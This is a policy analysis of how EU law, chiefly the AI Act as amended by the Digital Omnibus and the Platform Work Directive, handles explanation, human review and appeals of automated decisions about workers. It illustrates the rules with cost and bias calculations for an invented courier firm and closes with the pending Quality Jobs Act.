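Of the three, only Article 86 gives an individual a right to an explanation of a decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

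| Duty | Who owes it | What a worker or applicant can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Design for oversight (Article 14) | provider | nothing directly |
| Competent overseers, monitoring, logs (Article 26) | deployer | nothing directly |
| Notice that the system is in use (Article 26) | deployer | to be told, along with workers' representatives |
| Explanation (Article 86) | deployer | the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
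| Challenge, review and correction | nobody | nothing |

Because of the last row, Wolters Kluwer concludes that the Act does not give every worker the sequence of explanation, challenge and review in Convention No. 193. A courier could use Article 86 to learn that a missing arrival raised the fraud score, but would have to use another law to make the firm reconsider.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

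The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and the other uses in Annex III. The new date applies to Articles 14 and 26. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory authorities. It is separate from the pending amendments to the GDPR.

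Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But a Commission presentation to national governments, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), says that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Workers therefore cannot use this right in practice before December 2027.

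Many will have to wait longer, because the Act will apply to systems on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a type and model of system rather than an individual copy, so a vendor that sells a ranking model to one employer in November 2027 could sell the same model to 499 others in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. The Omnibus does not settle whether retraining a model on new data changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but private employers have none, so a firm could in principle keep an old system exempt for as long as it does not significantly change the design.

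The Omnibus made several other changes that affect employers:

- Employers must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission had proposed dropping the binding duty altogether. From December 2027, people assigned to oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.
- Employers that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously the Act allowed only providers to do so. It does not oblige employers to look.
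- An employer that turns an ordinary tool into a high-risk one, for instance by using parcel tracking to score couriers, can become its provider in law. The original vendor must then share documentation and known failure modes, unless it clearly specified that customers must not make that change. Vendors have an obvious reason to put such a sentence in every contract.
- Providers that consider their system exempt must still register it, but with less information. National authorities can ask for the full assessment. Inspectors in New York City have no comparable register of the tools that employers treat as exempt.

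### Is the software AI at all?

Stan argues that most of the tools in the OECD's survey are not AI, so the EU AI Act may not cover them. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude basic data processing, such as filtering records by fixed criteria, and simple predictions based on averages.

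Under these texts, Stan is right about a good deal of workplace software, probably including the fixed rule that flagged the tower-block courier.

The argument is too broad if it exempts every system without machine learning. The Omnibus's list of technologies for the bodies that certify AI includes expert systems and other knowledge-based systems. Software that draws conclusions from a large body of expertise can therefore be AI even when people wrote that expertise into it.

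The tutoring platform shows how hard it is to distinguish an AI system from simpler software. A score built from ratings and punctuality, with a cut-off at 4 out of 5, could come from a trained model or a few lines of arithmetic. In its example, the Commission calls the software an AI system from the start and considers only whether its use is high-risk. A tutor whose account is closed cannot tell which kind of software closed it. Nobody knows what share of management tools the definition excludes, partly because a manager answering a telephone survey may not know which kind the company uses.

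### Five points of comparison

The right-hand column of this table describes a workplace-level law that covers any software, as the Platform Work Directive does for platforms.

| | Technology-level rule (AI Act) | Workplace-level duty |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | AI intended for a listed use | any software that made or supported a listed decision |
| Moment of action | mostly before sale, then monitoring during use | when someone decides about a worker, and again on appeal |
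| Who holds the evidence | provider: training data and tests; deployer: logs under its control | employer: the records in the case; worker: photographs, messages and memory |
| Who can complain | anybody, to a market surveillance authority | the worker or a representative, to the employer and then a court |
| What is corrected | the system, for all its users | the decision, and the worker's pay and record |

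The fourth row favours the AI Act only on who can complain. Steptoe notes that any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so a union or a rival vendor could do so without finding an affected worker. The market surveillance authority, which checks products for compliance, enforces the Act but does not decide whether the complainant should get their job back.

Evidence is hard to get under both kinds of rule. A rejected applicant has no right under the Act to see a vendor's bias tests. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. An employer that rents its software might not hold the logs, and logs kept for only six months will not help a worker whose rating led to dismissal a year later.

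*Should we ban automated decisions?* (Adams-Prassl, 2025) makes a related distinction between challenges to individual decisions, which put humans "after the loop", and regular reviews of a system's overall effects, which put them "above the loop". A worker may need both kinds of oversight.

### A biased model at 500 employers

Suppose a vendor sells a ranking model to 500 employers, and each uses it on 100 men and 100 women a year. All the applicants are equally qualified, but the model shortlists 20% of the men and 16% of the women.

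| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Difference | Typical chance variation in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 20 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 4 | about 5 |
| All 500 employers | 10,000 of 50,000 | 8,000 of 50,000 | 2,000 | about 120 |

A single employer could not distinguish this bias from chance. A woman who appealed would also have little chance of success, because the reviewer would see that the software had ranked a good candidate below other good candidates, but would find no wrong date or missing document to correct. Even if the reviewer shortlisted her, the other 499 employers would still be using the same model.

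The vendor can detect the pattern by testing the model on enough applicants, and the Act requires providers to look for such bias and correct it. One correction then protects applicants at all 500 employers. If an employer does discover the bias, it must inform the provider and the authority, who can act on it for applicants at every employer.

This depends heavily on the vendor's honesty, because a vendor of hiring software checks its own product. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. The Act also does not require employers to reconsider the women the model has already kept off shortlists, about 2,000 a year. That would require a workplace-level duty to find and correct other cases with the same fault.

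### One wrong GPS record

Suppose the invented firm's fraud software is a trained model that the firm has tested properly. One courier's phone has a damaged GPS chip, which shows the courier 400 metres from every drop-off. The model gives a high fraud score, as it should when the data show a courier never arriving, and the firm closes the account.

Testing the model again would not reveal the mistake, because the courier makes only 20 of the firm's 200,000 daily deliveries, too few to affect any measure of accuracy or bias. Location data from 10,000 phones is still relevant and representative when one phone is broken, so the firm also seems to have met its duty on input data. A good overseer might notice the problem, but Article 26 does not require anyone to open this courier's file.

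The tracking tool that gave the firm's fraud model the bad record might not be high-risk, even though the fraud model would be. In another of the Commission's examples, a courier company uses AI to follow parcels and alert an employee when one leaves its expected route. The Commission places this system outside the employment entry because it supports delivery and does not evaluate workers.

An appeal easily corrects this failure because the courier's photographs show the parcels at the right doors, but it would not reveal whether the model treats women or older couriers unfairly.

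### A reviewer can override only what the screen shows

Each kind of rule also depends on the other. If a vendor's review screen contains only the courier's name, a fraud score and the buttons "confirm" and "request documents", even a reviewer with ample time and authority cannot open the location trace or reject the flag. An employer that rents the software usually can't add those functions.

Article 14 addresses this problem by requiring the provider to supply suitable interface tools and a way to override the output. It is less specific about evidence. The provider must enable overseers to interpret the output "as appropriate and proportionate", and a vendor could argue that a chart of the three factors that raised the score is enough. That chart would list "missing arrivals" as the main factor but not show that every phone loses its signal in that building.

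For software that is not AI, Article 14 does not apply at all. A workplace-level law can close this gap by regulating what employers may use:

> An employer may use software for a decision covered by this law only if a reviewer can see the records behind each output, enter a different decision and reverse the effects of the first.

A small employer that cannot dictate terms to a large vendor could still get the functions it needs, because every customer in the country would need the same ones. A vendor that refused to build them would lose that market.

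Oversight rules for the technology also depend on protections in the workplace. A well-designed override button does nothing if a supervisor penalises people for pressing it, and Article 14 binds the provider, who has no control over that supervisor. Appeals can also reveal faults that the provider did not think to test for. Article 26 already requires deployers to monitor their systems and inform providers where relevant. Lawmakers could specify that repeated successful appeals on the same ground always count as relevant.

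### Do two regimes duplicate work?

Employers have some reason to complain about overlapping rules. From December 2027, a European delivery platform that uses a high-risk system may have to inform couriers about it under the AI Act, the GDPR and the Platform Work Directive. The AI Act and the directive each require trained staff with authority to oversee the system. If a courier disputes a flag, a market surveillance authority, a data protection authority and a labour inspectorate could each question the firm about the same software and reach different conclusions. Pape reports that the Commission may use its planned Quality Jobs Act to clarify how the rules interact and reduce paperwork, while the employers' federation BusinessEurope warns against excessive regulation.

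The AI Act already limits some of the overlap. Its right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide an equivalent right. AlgoSoc criticises the article containing this right as still overshadowed by the GDPR, but the arrangement spares firms a second explanation. Employers can also reuse the provider's information in the data protection assessments that the GDPR requires. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92*, the duty to tell workers about a planned system covers cases that other information and consultation laws do not.

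The two test failures are the stronger reply. A bias test and an appeal both concern "oversight", but neither could have replaced the other, so dropping one as a duplicate would leave either the 2,000 women or the courier without protection. The AI Act also does not prevent a national law on override and appeal, because Article 2(11) lets countries keep or introduce rules that are more favourable to workers (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

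Lawmakers can remove the real duplication without removing either duty. For AI built into products such as lifts, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection. It created no such power for employment systems. A narrower version would suit them better. One notice to workers, one training record and one log would satisfy every law that requires them, and one authority would lead each case. Reviewing flags, the most time-consuming part of the work, would not double even without this change. If the invented firm spends 200 hours a month on it, those hours can count under both laws.

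## Costs, and the alternatives of bans and collective bargaining

The invented firm's 200 hours of review cost $9,000 a month at $45 an hour, even if the firm can count them under two laws at once. That is 90 cents for each of its 10,000 couriers, or 0.15 cents for each of its six million deliveries.

Human review takes staff time, delays the removal of dangerous or dishonest workers, and makes decisions less uniform. It can also reveal how fraud detection works, and it burdens small firms more than large ones.

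### The break-even sum

In the earlier example, the firm's reviewers catch 15 of the 30 wrong flags each month and drop 27 of the 270 justified ones. Suppose a wrongful deactivation costs a courier $2,000, or four weeks' work at $100 a day. The review then saves couriers

15 × $2,000 = $30,000

which leaves $21,000 after the reviewers' pay. Dividing that by the dropped flags gives

$21,000 / 27 ≈ $780

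The review is therefore worth its cost unless dropping a flag leads to more than about $780 of harm on average. A courier who steals a $20 meal every shift would take 39 shifts to do that much harm, and the software would probably flag them again before then, though a single serious assault could cost far more.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Wrongful deactivations prevented | Justified flags dropped | Review pays if a dropped flag costs less than |
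|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 27 | $780 |
| a wrongful deactivation costs $1,000 | 15 | 27 | $220 |
| reviewers catch 80% and release 5% | 24 | 14 | $2,900 |
| reviewers release one flag in ten at random | 3 | 27 | never pays |
| only 1% of flags are wrong | 1 or 2 | 30 | never pays |

If reviewers catch half of the wrong flags, at least 3% of flags must be wrong for the $9,000 to be worth spending, even if dropped flags do no harm. An employer with very accurate software could fairly ask for a lighter duty if it proves that accuracy with fresh checks of a random sample. The calculation also counts only lost income, and a false accusation of theft harms a person in other ways too.

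Appeals correct errors more cheaply than the review step does. If the firm had no review step, and 40% of the wrongly flagged couriers and 10% of the others appealed, it would receive 39 appeals a month. At 40 minutes each, these would take 26 hours and cost $1,170. If 70% of the wrongly flagged couriers who appealed won, the firm would restore about eight accounts for roughly $140 each, compared with $600 for each error that the review step prevents. The review step costs more mainly because it also protects couriers who never appeal. With appeals alone, about 22 wrongly flagged couriers would stay locked out, and those who won would have lost income while they waited.

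The firm pays the $9,000, while the couriers receive the $30,000, so a firm that considers only its own accounts will skip the review even when it pays overall. A duty to compensate workers who win appeals changes this. If 28% of wrongly deactivated couriers appeal and win, preventing 15 such cases saves the firm

15 × 0.28 × $2,000 = $8,400

in compensation, which nearly covers the reviewers' pay. If twice as many appealed, the firm would save $16,800 and make a profit on its reviewers.

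Official estimates are subject to the same uncertainty about error rates. The European Parliament's research service published an assessment of the added value of EU rules on algorithmic management in October 2025. Two months later, the Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) called for such rules but still asked the European Commission to assess their impact, with separate tests for competitiveness and small firms.

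### Delay, inconsistency and gaming

If accounts stay open for two working days while a reviewer examines each flag, the 270 rightly flagged couriers work a combined 540 extra days a month. In a bad case, where each steals a $20 meal a day, the delay costs $10,800, more than the reviewers' pay, and the break-even figure falls from $780 to about $380. If the firm instead closed the accounts during the review, the 30 wrongly flagged couriers would lose $6,000 in income. Reviewing suspected theft and violence first would reduce either cost without adding staff.

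Human reviewers are also less consistent than a rule. If one reviewer releases 5% of justified flags and another releases 15%, the average is still the 10% used above, but a dishonest courier is three times as likely to keep the account with the second reviewer. The European Parliament lists greater consistency among the possible benefits of algorithmic management. To see where its reviewers disagree, the firm could have a second person re-examine 20 files a month without seeing the first verdict, which would take about 13 hours. But applying a rule consistently has little value when the rule is wrong, as it is for everyone who delivers to the tower block.

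Employers also worry that workers who learn how a score is built will manipulate it. The risk depends on whether workers can improve the score without doing the job properly. A courier who learns that lateness counts can improve the score only by arriving on time. But if couriers know that missing arrivals trigger a fraud flag, one could carry the meal to the door, let the phone record the arrival, and then leave with the food. A law can therefore require firms to disclose performance targets in full, but let them withhold fraud thresholds from the general workforce and show a flagged courier only the records in their own case.

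The objection is stronger against broad notices than against individual explanations. In the Oxford policy brief, Adams-Prassl proposes that employers could tell every affected worker about all of a system's inputs, variables and weightings. Parliament's resolution would limit the general notice to what workers need in order to do their jobs, understand how the system affects decisions about them, and exercise their rights.

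### The burden on small firms

Small and medium-sized firms make up 99% of businesses in the EU, and according to the resolution, 64% of them regard regulation or paperwork as their biggest problem. A review duty has two kinds of cost, only one of which is much worse for a small firm.

Suppose a restaurant has 20 couriers and its software flags the same 3% of them each month. That is about one flag every seven weeks, and the review costs $18 a month. The restaurant must also write a procedure, train somebody and prepare the notices. If this takes 20 hours a year, it costs $900, or $45 per courier. If the invented firm spends ten times as long on this work, it pays $9,000 a year, or 90 cents per courier.

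Exempting small firms from review would save the restaurant the $18 but leave its workers unprotected. Reducing the preparation required would do more good, for instance by providing official model notices and requiring vendors to build the log into their software. The restaurant's only manager cannot hear an appeal against their own decision, so a trade association could supply a reviewer for the two or three cases a year.

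Parliament took a similar approach. Its proposed law would apply to every employer, but the administrative burden would have to suit the employer's size, the technology and the level of risk.

### What employers' organisations say

BusinessEurope (2026) opens its response to the Commission's first consultation on the Quality Jobs Act by arguing that "Quality jobs are a result of competitiveness." The federation considers job quality in Europe generally good and much higher than in other parts of the world, according to Pape, and warns against measures that could undermine social dialogue.

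Europe's average job quality does little to help someone who lost a job because of a wrong record. The competitiveness argument is also weak against this duty alone, since a cost of 0.15 cents per delivery is unlikely to decide which firm wins a customer, and rival firms in the same city would have to pay it too. The argument is stronger against the combined burden of many separate laws, which national associations emphasise.

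Germany's main employers' association, the BDA, objects in its *Position paper on the European Commission's proposed Quality Jobs Act* (2026) to "even more bureaucracy" for AI and algorithmic management, arguing that numerous EU and national rules already cover them. Those rules do overlap for a platform that uses high-risk AI, but they leave gaps for others, such as warehouse workers whose targets come from a simple program.

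BDA's earlier *Position paper on AI and algorithmic management at work* (2026) is more constructive. It proposes adding cross-references between the GDPR, the AI Act, the Platform Work Directive and the safety laws, following a "once-only principle". In *Quality Jobs Act* (2026), Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, likewise asks the EU to prioritise streamlining. Lawmakers could accept both proposals and still create a right to review.

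### Bans on particular uses

An appeal needs a decision that the worker knows about. Some uses of software do harm without one, and others remain harmful however carefully someone reviews the result. For these, lawmakers can ban the use itself. Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to use automated systems to

- process data about a person's emotional or psychological state,
- process private conversations, including those with other workers or a union,
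- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work,
- predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union,
- infer characteristics such as ethnicity, migration status, religion, health or union membership, or
- identify someone by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's.

The article protects self-employed workers as well as employees, and it applies from the start of recruitment.

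Suppose the invented firm's software read couriers' messages, picked out 50 who seemed likely to organise, and sent them slightly fewer orders. None of the 50 would receive a notice, and a courier who complained about a quiet week would not know what to look for. Under Article 7, an inspector who found the feature could act without proving that anyone had lost orders.

A ban covers only the uses that lawmakers thought to list. For example, the fraud rule that flagged the tower-block courier is lawful under Article 7 because the firm collected the location data while the courier was working.

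Drafters can also ban too much. Parliament's resolution would extend similar prohibitions to all workplaces, but its list covers "biometric data of the workers" without limiting this to identification. Read literally, the list would ban a fingerprint lock on a laboratory door. It also includes any processing of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which could stop an employer from testing whether its software discriminates. A law based on the resolution would need an exception for such tests, which the recently amended AI Act allows where they are strictly necessary.

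#### The proposal to prohibit automated termination

Adams-Prassl proposes to "Prohibit automated termination in all circumstances". The detailed version would still allow software to be used in dismissals, but it requires meaningful human involvement in each one. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exceptions for consent or contract. The directive already imposes much the same rule on platforms, and the proposal would extend it to ordinary workplaces. However, it does not define "meaningful", and a manager who approved 300 dismissals in ten minutes would claim to satisfy it.

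A full ban would forbid employers from using software's output in a dismissal. The invented firm's managers would then have to look for fraud among 200,000 deliveries a day without software. They would miss most of it, and their suspicions would be harder to test for bias than a written rule.

Another of the brief's options does not look like a ban but would restrict employers much more. Employers could use an algorithmic management system only if it was strictly necessary for the employment contract, required by law or needed to protect someone's vital interests. They could no longer rely on the worker's consent or on their own "legitimate interests", a legal ground in the GDPR that firms commonly use for fraud prevention. The invented firm would have to show that it could not perform its contracts with couriers without a fraud score. It might fail to show this, because delivery firms operated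 before fraud scores existed.

A ban on systems that are not strictly necessary would make employers justify a system before using it, which a right of appeal does not do. It could also remove useful systems along with harmful ones. For example, a rota program that saves a hospital time is rarely strictly necessary, because somebody could draw up the rota by hand.

The brief's proposed right to an accurate decision is easier to defend. It would require an employer to correct a decision whenever the facts or reasons behind it proved "erroneous or unlawful". Under Article 11 of the directive, a worker who has disproved the facts may still have to show that the decision infringed a right.

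### Limits on what the system may demand

If the invented firm cuts the time allowed for a delivery from 25 minutes to 20, a courier who needs 22 minutes to make it while obeying the traffic rules will be late every time. An appeal would not help, because the records are accurate.

Article 12 of the directive bans undue pressure and requires an assessment of risks, including accidents, stress and physical strain. Both rules apply to the 20-minute target itself, so the article allows a challenge to it. One successful challenge would change the target for every courier the article covers.

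Data protection law cannot do this. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with the GDPR while setting unreasonable targets.

The weakness of Article 12 is the word "undue". A platform will argue that some couriers manage 20 minutes, and an inspector may have no idea how long a delivery should take. California's law on warehouse quotas, in force since 2022, is more concrete. An employer there may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal or rest breaks or using the toilet. A general rule could follow the same approach:

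> An employer may not penalise a worker for missing a target that experienced workers cannot usually meet while taking their breaks and following safety rules.

The firm's own data would show whether experienced couriers usually met the target but not how many ran red lights to do so, which is one reason to ask the couriers.

Article 12 also leaves out the genuinely self-employed, even though they face the same traffic. Parliament's resolution would give similar protection to employees in every sector and require employers to assess the risks with workers' representatives.

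### Influence over the design

Workers' representatives can also change a rule before it harms anybody. If they persuaded the invented firm to ignore a missing arrival wherever other couriers' phones also lose signal, and this removed ten of the 30 wrong flags, ten fewer couriers a month would face a false accusation and the firm would save almost seven hours of review.

How much influence employees' representatives have depends on the legal form of their involvement. Article 13 of the directive requires the platform to consult them, so it must listen and reply, but it can go ahead without their agreement.

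Parliament wants to extend consultation to all sectors by treating new systems as substantial changes in work organisation, along with updates that directly affect pay, evaluation, tasks or working time. Under the EU's 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees, employers must discuss such changes "with a view to reaching an agreement". Adams-Prassl would instead add a new category to the directive, so that consultation also covers the earlier stages of buying and configuring software. But the duty to seek agreement applies only to the existing category of substantial changes, so lawmakers who adopted this proposal would have to extend the duty to the new category.

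The 2002 directive also lets countries limit consultation to firms with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20. Many workers in small firms would therefore gain nothing from either version.

Germany goes further by requiring works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a firm, to agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. A works council could therefore refuse the 20-minute allowance as part of a tracking system until the firm offered a better one, whereas a body with consultation rights could only object. Adams-Prassl treats consultation as the minimum and would extend stronger rights like Germany's to algorithmic management where they already exist.

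#### Evidence from three German firms

Aloisi and De Stefano report that in an OECD experiment in three German firms, consulting workers preserved the software's productivity gains and improved job quality. This contradicts the fear employers may have that involving workers will reduce the efficiency they bought the software for.

Three firms are too few to settle the matter, and German managers have more practice than most in dealing with works councils. The experiment also tested consultation, which Aloisi and De Stefano argue is not enough. They say workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence, so collective bargaining should cover both its introduction and its design. Their argument is plausible, but evidence that consultation worked does not show that bargaining would work better.

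Survey figures in Parliament's resolution give a better reason to doubt consultation as firms practise it, since a duty to consult achieves little if staff do not notice the consultation. More than half of employers and managers say they informed staff about the use of digital technology at work, but fewer than half of employed people say their employer told them. Only 18% report a detailed explanation that included the drawbacks and their rights.

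#### Why individuals still need an appeal

Collective bargaining also has limits. A union might agree to give the best shifts to long-serving couriers, which would suit most of its members and harm the newest ones. Negotiators also cannot foresee every damaged phone or unusual building. An individual appeal protects workers whose problems the agreement does not cover or whom the majority outvotes.

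| Tool | What it reaches that an individual appeal does not | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use (Article 7) | secret profiling, even if no decision follows | errors in permitted uses |
| Limit on demands (Article 12) | an unsafe target that the software measures correctly | a false record about one worker |
| Collective influence (Article 13, works councils) | a harsh or faulty rule, before it takes effect | cases that the negotiators did not foresee |

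A minimum standard need not replace collective bargaining, though BusinessEurope's warning about social dialogue would be a good argument against a law that did. Parliament's resolution would let unions and employers negotiate more favourable rules, and would forbid countries from using the new law as an excuse to reduce existing protection.

### Parliament's resolution of December 2025

The European Parliament generally cannot propose EU laws itself, so on 17 December 2025 it used its power to ask the Commission to propose one. The resolution adopts the directive's broad trigger, which covers decisions "taken or supported" by software, for every worker and employer in the Union.

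Humans would have to make all decisions about hiring, termination, contract renewal, pay changes and discipline, and those decisions would be subject to human review. The people overseeing the software would need competence, training and the authority to override it. Workers could ask for an explanation of any decision that affected the essentials of their job, and for a review if they believed the decision infringed their rights.

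The resolution repeats several weaknesses of the Platform Work Directive. An explanation would be due "in reasonable time", with no fixed number of days. The reviewer would not have to be someone new to the case, and the duty to remedy a decision would again apply only if the decision infringed rights. Job applicants would get information about the software when they applied, but the right to request a review belongs to "workers". The resolution is weaker than the directive on the speed of review, because it sets no deadline, while the directive gives platforms two weeks to reply.

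The rule on pay could also backfire. If the invented firm employed its couriers and its software set a different price for each order, humans might have to approve 200,000 pay changes a day. At two seconds each, the approvals would take 111 hours a day and achieve nothing. The final law should apply the rule to changes in a worker's rate or pay formula, and let workers appeal patterns in the prices of individual orders.

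One part would go beyond the directive's appeal procedure by letting workers or their representatives make the employer review the system itself if they had a justified concern about bias, faults or danger to health. They could do this without anyone having lost a job first. For example, four couriers who noticed the trouble at the tower block could ask the firm to examine the location rule as it applies to all couriers.

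The Commission answered by letter on 10 March 2026 (European Commission, *Quality in employment and working conditions*, 2026). It has since been preparing its own proposal.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one topic of the planned Act, alongside health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. Twelve trade unions and 22 employers' organisations took part in the first consultation, and the second ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. The Commission says it wants to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred", which could mean anything from a right to have decisions reversed to a mention in a guidance document.

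The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) called for a binding law in its reply to the first consultation, and industriAll Europe reports that ETUC later asked for a separate directive on AI at work. ETUC's members describe unfair automated dismissals and invasive surveillance. When the second consultation opened, ETUC called the proposals "not ambitious enough", partly because the Commission still listed non-legislative options, according to industriAll Europe.

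Governments also disagree. Agence Europe's *Quality jobs member states split on need for a new initiative* reports that Austria's minister welcomed a European framework, while Belgium, Sweden and Estonia were among the sceptics. Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president in charge, promised to find the "right balance".

Algorithmic management also competes with the Act's other subjects for attention. The 800 workers who rallied outside the Commission on 1 December 2026 made demands about subcontracting, labour agencies and inspections, according to EFBWW, the European construction workers' federation. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several. With separate directives, the rules on software could advance faster or slower than the rest, but they would also be easier to drop.

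The Commission had not published the Act by 7 December 2026, so there was no official proposal on human review to assess. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to publish it on 15 December and that unions were already asking the Commission to rework it.

After the Commission publishes its proposal, Parliament and the national governments must still agree on a text. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws came five years later. At the same pace, any new right to review for office and warehouse workers could take effect in late 2031.
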